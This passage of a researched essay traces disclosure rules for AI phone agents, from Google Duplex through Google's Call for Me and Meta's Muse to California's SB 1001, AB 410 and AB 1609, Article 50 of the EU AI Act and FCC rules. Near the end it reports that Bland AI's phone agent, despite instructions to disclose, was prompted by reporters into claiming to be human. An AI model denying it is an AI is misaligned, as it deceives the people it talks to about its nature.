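The reporters' own experience was worse than either number. People made three of their four successful bookings, and Chen and Metz concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans". Four bookings are too few to support that. If a person starts a quarter of all calls, there is about a one in 20 chance that people will start at least three out of four. But two of the three were at the same Tibetan restaurant, where Google suggested it had used a person because it lacked signs that the place took reservations. Counting those two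 as one case raises the chance to about one in six. The sample also left out calls that ended without a booking. Google's figures are still the better guide, although only Google could check them.

Google also used people when it thought the user might be a spammer. Nick Fox, the executive in charge of the Assistant, said the company wasn't aggressively trying to remove human callers, because doing so could make the calls worse for business owners. That's a reasonable policy, but it complicates disclosure. Leviathan and Matias had described operators who took over difficult calls, but had not mentioned operators who placed calls from the start. An opening line written for software doesn't fit calls placed by people. It also becomes inaccurate when a call that begins as "automated" passes to a person halfway through. Neither Google's figures nor the newspaper's account shows whether operators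 announced the change.

The software did well in the one booking it made alone. The manager of Bowl'd, Jin Park, kept asking it to repeat the date and the size of the party, then asked whether there would be children. It replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't too sure. Although the software had introduced itself as automated, Park said afterwards that it was "like a real person talking". That supports the suspicion that an opening disclosure does little to change how the rest of a call feels. Nobody in the account asked the software whether it was a robot, so the account provides no evidence about disclosure on request, where the software identifies itself only if asked.

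The Verge talked to restaurant workers that same month. Slashdot's *One Year Later, Restaurants Are Still Confused By Google Duplex* (2019) excerpted the article, which found that many of them ignored calls that did not display a person's name. Mark Seaman, a manager at Queens Bully in New York, often avoided calls from businesses because so many were trying to sell him something. A caller ID that reads "Google Assistant" is in effect disclosure before anyone answers, and an employee who gets many sales calls has a good reason not to pick up. The Verge judged that Duplex had so far had little effect on service workers, "aside from occasionally freaking them out".

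### Search, Gemini and Muse

Google's later products brought AI calling to many more people. In July 2025, Stein (2025) announced in *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* that Google Search would phone local businesses across the United States to ask about prices and availability. Someone looking for a pet groomer could press "Have AI check pricing" and get a comparison of several businesses. The customer can see from the button that an AI will call, but neither Stein's announcement nor the help page gives the words the groomer hears, or what the caller replies if the groomer asks whether it is a machine. Stein wrote that businesses are "always in control" through their profile settings, but this control is limited to opting out of the calls.

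Google launched Call for Me on 24 September 2026. Li (2026), in *Pixel 11 starts testing ‘Call for Me’*, found it reminiscent of Duplex. Gemini, Google's AI model and assistant, places the call from the user's phone, works through the menus, waits on hold and talks to whoever answers. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, Gemini first introduces itself as an AI assistant and says it is calling on the user's behalf. This is the most explicit opening disclosure of any Google calling product so far, because "AI assistant" is harder to misunderstand than "Google Assistant" was. Oberoi wrote on launch day and did not give the exact script or cover how Gemini answers if someone asks later in the call what it is.

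The spoken introduction matters more than it did in 2019. According to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026), Call for Me uses the customer's own number, so the restaurant's phone no longer identifies Google. Workers who ignore calls from company names will probably answer more of these calls, but an employee who misses the first sentence won't see on the screen that Google is calling. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point, so the restaurant may hear an AI and then a person on the same call. Google's help page covers calls that customers request through Search or Maps but doesn't mention Call for Me, so it is unclear whether a business that has opted out will still get Call for Me calls.

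Google launched the feature as a preview for paying Gemini subscribers in the United States with a Pixel 11, and extended it to the Pixel 10 in November. Schenck (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, described signs that Google was planning to let Gemini phone friends and family as well as businesses, to pass on information or to ask questions and report the answers.

Meta released its equivalent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse is an AI agent that also sends email and makes purchases. A week later Meta widened a test of Muse's phone calls to US businesses, and in mid-November it opened calling to subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. Neither Keverenge's account of the November release nor the earlier coverage of the test gives the opening words of a call.

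That coverage does show that Meta risked losing calls by disclosing. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), which summarised Reuters' findings from internal posts about Muse, reported that some businesses hung up when they realised they were talking to an AI. The summary leaves out whether Muse had told them or they had worked it out from the voice. In Meta's internal tests, passing calls to human agents raised the success rate to between 95 and 98 percent, from a much lower rate with the AI alone. Part of the gap may come from people being better at awkward phone calls. Still, it fits Google's experience since 2018, when Fox told the Associated Press, "We have seen businesses hang up."

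Meta responded much as Google had, by having people make calls, but this time the users didn't know. In September it switched on human calling for half of its employees, who could opt out. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quoted an employee's complaint that a tester learned only after the call that a human had made it. The tester had shared information on the assumption that only software would handle it. A Meta executive admitted that bringing in people without clear disclosure had been a mistake, and the company withdrew the feature for the time being. A spokesman promised to release it only "with the proper disclosures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, noted that he didn't specify what the disclosures would be or who would get them. A salon that answers the phone and a customer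 who has typed in private details need to know different things, and the promise might cover only one of them.

Keverenge lists other companies' agents that can also phone people, including Grok Bot, a Concierge service from the startup Instinct, and Anthropic's Claude, which needs an outside service such as AgentPhone to place a call. Grok Bot can call US businesses, as well as individuals who have agreed to receive its calls. It is the only one of the three that requires advance consent, and only from individuals. Keverenge compares the products' prices, features and availability, but not what the agents say about themselves to the person who answers.

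## Disclosure rules for AI agents and what they owe to the episode

The European Union and California now have laws that require some machines to identify themselves. The earliest rules can't be traced to Duplex, because two AI researchers had proposed such rules before the demonstration, and a California bill on the subject was already three months old when Pichai played the recordings.

### Proposals from before the demonstration

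Toby Walsh set out his "Turing Red Flag" law in 2015. He named it after Alan Turing, who proposed a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and after a Victorian law that required someone to walk ahead of a road locomotive with a red flag. Walsh's law has two parts: designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The calls Google played in May 2018 would have broken both parts. The introduction Google added later met the second, but a voice that says "um" is still hard to reconcile with the first.

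Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed a simpler rule in The New York Times in September 2017. He wrote that an AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human. One of his examples was a chatbot that worked as a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech, where students took it for a person. His rule did not restrict how a machine may sound, so Duplex could have kept its fillers and complied by clearly saying in one sentence that it was not human.

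### California's bot law

Robert Hertzberg, a Democratic state senator from the Los Angeles area, introduced Senate Bill 1001 on 5 February 2018, according to California Target Book's *SB 1001* (2018). Two Senate committees approved it, by 8 votes to 1 and 5 to 1, before Duplex was widely known outside Google.

The bill was a response to fake accounts on social media. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), an analysis for a hearing on 24 April, discussed automated accounts that spread propaganda before the 2016 presidential election and companies that sold Twitter followers. Euronews (2018) reported that Hertzberg also had a personal reason, since bots had attacked him over a bail reform bill. Eaves (2018) interviewed him in August, three months after the demonstration, for *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*. He talked about firms that deceive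 investors with invented followers and bots that stirred up both sides of the gun debate after the Parkland school shooting, but did not mention Duplex.

An early draft fit Duplex better than the final law did. The 14 March draft defined a bot as software that imitates a person so well that a reasonable person cannot tell the difference. For audio, it required a clear spoken disclosure at the start of the communication, as critics would demand of Google two months later. But it too applied only online, and in April Hertzberg agreed to narrow the definition to online accounts because opponents thought it too broad.

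After the demonstration, the legislature narrowed the bill again, to bots that try to make a sale or sway a vote. If lawmakers had been reacting to Duplex, they would presumably have extended the bill to phone calls. In June 2018, when Duplex was still in the news, US Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a federal bill that also dealt only with software that imitates people on social media.

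Someone at Google was following a legislative proposal for spoken disclosure before Pichai played two calls that included none. Google listed the bill, SB 1001, in its state lobbying report for January to March 2018 and again in the next two quarters. The reports don't give Google's position on the bill or show that the Duplex team had heard of it.

Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a bot's user breaks the law only if several conditions all hold. The table applies these conditions to a booking call like the ones in the May recordings.

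| Condition | Does an undisclosed booking call meet it? |
|---|---|
| The bot is an automated online account | Probably not: the caller is a voice on a phone line |
| It contacts a person in California "online", meaning on a public website or application | Probably not: the employee answers an ordinary phone |
| Its user intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity | Disputed |
| The purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication | No: a real customer wants the appointment |
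| The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote | Arguably: the caller asks a salon to sell a haircut |

The fourth condition would probably protect most booking calls even if a court treated a phone call as "online", because a caller that hides what it is but tells the truth about the booking has not deceived anyone about the content. Disclosure is also a complete defence, so the later Duplex calls that opened by clearly stating that the caller was automated would have been protected.

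Dice complained about this gap just after the signing in *A.I. May Have Met Its Ethical Match in California Senate Bill 1001* (2018), calling Duplex the "most glaring example" of a bot that does business without saying what it is. Dice also wrote that Duplex had not identified itself in any demonstration, but that had stopped being true in June. Gershgorn's *A New Law Means California's Bots Have to Disclose They're Not Human* (2018) reported, citing Hertzberg's office, that the law specifically targeted deceptive commercial and political bots.

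People connect the bill with Duplex because the press put them side by side almost immediately. On 24 May, AI News (2018) introduced the bill to readers by recalling how Duplex had disturbed people. In August, Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, asked legislators to delay the bill and named Duplex as an example of the purely automated systems it appeared to cover. Consumers Union meant this as a criticism, because it thought that people ran most malicious accounts with some help from software and that a definition built around full automation would miss them.

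In *Siri*, a note to clients about the new law, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that the passage of SB 1001 might encourage further disclosure proposals, which might cover Duplex. The firm also pointed out that the law contains no penalties of its own. Prosecutors would probably have to use California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and would have to prove intent.

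These documents show that Duplex became a standard example in the debate over SB 1001, but none cites it as a reason for the bill. The demonstration may have won over a few legislators who voted later, but the April committee votes show that the bill had ample support without it.

### Is the mistake itself a harm?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, made the most careful case against the bill. On 12 April, before the demonstration, it wrote to a Senate committee to oppose it (EFF, 2018). About two weeks after I/O, EFF published a post that opened with Duplex and repeated the accusation that Google was "ethically lost".

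In that post, EFF welcomed Google's promise to disclose. It wrote that labeling Duplex might well make sense because people could then adjust how they respond. But it distinguished a company's choice to label its product from a law that compels everyone to do so. A bot's words are often a person's words passed through a program, so a compulsory label interferes with that person's speech. The government needs a good reason to do that under the First Amendment. EFF argued that talking to a bot you believe is human "does not alone constitute a cognizable First Amendment harm."

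On this view, a law must address some further damage. Using thousands of bots to fake public support for a candidate manipulates an election, and a narrow law against that could be justified. A general law would also catch people who do no such damage. In a letter to Hertzberg on 21 May, EFF (2018) cited artists whose work depends on leaving the audience unsure whether a person is behind an account. It also warned that enforcement could expose anonymous speakers. The bill then gave platforms 72 hours to investigate a reported bot, and EFF expected them to mislabel real people, such as users of speech-to-text software.

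Hertzberg replied, in his interview with Eaves, that he didn't want to control "one bit of the content". People could say anything through as many computers as they liked, provided listeners knew a computer was speaking. He accepted anonymity and even pseudonyms, because a human being is still behind them. He objected to a false impression that the speaker was "a friend down the street", which he regarded as fraud.

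That answers the worry about censorship well, but it doesn't fully address EFF's main point. Fraud normally means that somebody loses something because of the lie, and EFF was asking what the listener loses. For a booking call, one modest answer is the courtesy that Novella would have resented wasting on a machine. EFF itself conceded that knowing the caller is a machine has some use when it mentioned adjusting one's response. The real disagreement is over whether that is enough to justify a legal duty, as opposed to good manners.

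The legislature moved much closer to EFF's position. The final law covers only sales and votes, and it drops the duties on platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the legislature narrowed the bill to avoid a constitutional challenge, though Hertzberg told Eaves that lobbyists for Twitter and Facebook were fighting him over the platforms' duties. The free-speech objection is therefore more likely than Duplex to have shaped the text.

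California revisited the issue in 2025 with Assembly Bill 410, which would have dropped the conditions about intent, sales and votes. It would have required any bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human to disclose what it was when it first communicated, and to answer truthfully if someone asked later. EFF objected again, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) responded that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. The committee's staff also argued that a machine-learning system's output is less closely tied to any human's message than a hand-written program's, so a rule about it is less likely to restrict a person's speech. Finally, they saw a strong case that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine in almost any setting where they could be mistaken.

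The second argument is weaker for booking calls than for chatbots in general, because the caller passes on a particular customer's request. The staff admitted that a bot's speech could be so close to a person's own message that free-speech rights would apply. Their last argument directly contradicts EFF, but they supported it mainly with a quotation from the historian Yuval Noah Harari about machines that master language, rather than with evidence of harm.

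By then, newer AI voices had replaced Duplex as the worrying example. The analysis described Sesame, a startup whose synthetic voice was designed to stumble over words, and Bland AI, whose phone agent had posed as a human when reporters prompted it to. The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2, but a Senate committee shelved it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Europe's rule reaches the phone

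Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much closer to what Duplex's critics wanted. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty applies even if no one intends to mislead and nothing is being sold.

The EU disclosure rule clearly covers phone calls. NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven*, a Dutch report from the day the rule took effect, used the example of Eva, an AI assistant that answers the phone at a dental practice in Rotterdam. Duplex makes calls rather than answering them, but the rule does not distinguish between the two. A receptionist who picks up a call from Duplex is interacting with an AI system, just as a patient who calls Eva is. A company that offered a service like Duplex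 in the EU today would therefore have to tell the restaurant at the start of the call that the caller is an AI.

The duty to disclose doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, in the circumstances, that the caller is an AI. The duty therefore depends partly on how human the caller sounds. A flat, robotic caller might not need to announce itself, but one that hesitates and says "mm-hmm" almost certainly would. Europe allows human-sounding voices, which the first half of Walsh's rule might have banned, but requires disclosure when companies use them.

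The technology expert Bert Hubert told NPO Radio 1 that the Dutch government had been very slow on enforcement and had divided supervision among about eight bodies.

Neither Article 50 nor its explanatory recital mentions Duplex. The recital refers to the risks of impersonation and deception, which fit the 2018 complaint well but also fit many other cases. In April 2019, less than a year after the demonstration, an expert group advising the European Commission wrote that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI. Its members almost certainly knew about Duplex. But the timing and the resemblance are only circumstantial evidence that Duplex influenced the rule, and Walsh's proposal resembles Article 50 at least as closely as the Duplex complaint does.

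### AB 1609 covers the other end of the line

California's newest rule sounds as if it should cover Duplex. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609 on 28 September 2026. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) summarises it as requiring companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*).

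The statutory text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) uses narrower definitions. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a "customer service chatbot" as an AI system that such a business uses to serve or support customers in connection with the sale or delivery of goods or services, and a "customer" as a natural person living in California. The business may not present the chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must also disclose, in the medium where the chatbot interacts with the customer, that the chatbot is artificial.

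If a Californian phones an airline and an AI answers, the airline will probably have to disclose it. But if the Californian's own AI assistant phones a restaurant, the law gives the restaurant's employee no right to be told, because the employee is not the customer. Even if Google has enough revenue to be covered and the booking call counts as part of a service to its user, the customer is then the user, who already knows that an AI is calling. The law also exempts phone lines that businesses use only to deal with each other.

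AB 1609 also requires that when a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or else offer an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) traced the issue back to SB 1001 and described customers stuck in loops with chatbots that cannot solve their problem, adding, "Everybody hates them." A union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill, and its supporters were also worried about jobs. A receptionist fooled by a polite and competent caller has very little in common with a customer demanding that a bot connect them to a representative. Any influence Duplex had on AB 1609 was at best indirect, through SB 1001, a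 bot law that Duplex did not cause.

### Federal rules on artificial voices

US federal law regulates AI voices on the phone mainly by requiring consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls. Callers therefore need the recipient's prior consent to use an AI-generated voice in a call to a cellphone, as Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) explained. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked for an exemption for political calls, but a commission spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request.

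The obvious background to the ruling is the calls that New Hampshire voters had received 18 days earlier in an apparent clone of President Biden's voice. For booking calls, the ruling's effect may depend on the type of phone line the business uses, which the caller cannot easily see. The consent rule covers cellphones, and the 1991 law has a separate rule for home lines, but an ordinary business landline generally falls outside both. A hairdresser who takes bookings on a mobile phone may therefore have more protection than a large restaurant with a landline.

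An older California rule goes further than any of the newer ones because it requires callers to ask permission as well as make disclosures. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410, a human voice must introduce any call from an automatic dialling machine, ask whether the person agrees to hear the recorded message, and say if the recording uses an artificial voice. Legislators wrote the rule for machines that play recordings, and it fits poorly with software that holds a conversation.

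### At the start, or only on request

AI companies have written their own rules about what a model may say when a business gives it a human-sounding name and personality. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets a business assign Claude a different AI persona, but says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction, where a user who has set up a story may want Claude to keep playing a human character.

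The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, was more flexible. By default, the assistant should confirm whether a user is talking to a human or an AI, but a developer could override this with explicit instructions, within the limits of OpenAI's other rules. The wording also concerned users, and a receptionist who answers a booking call isn't a user. Neither document names Duplex.

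A promise not to deny being a machine only helps people who ask. It would have done little for the salon employee in 2018, who had no reason to ask, and fewer people will think to ask as the voices become more natural. Article 50 offers stronger protection because it requires disclosure upfront, whether or not the person is suspicious. But someone who misses the opening sentence can then only rely on getting a truthful answer later in the call. AB 410 would have required both upfront disclosure and a truthful answer when asked.

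A written disclosure rule also depends on the system following it. The Assembly committee's account described a mock call from a dermatology office in which Bland AI's agent had instructions to disclose that it was an AI. Wired reporters still got it to claim that it was human.
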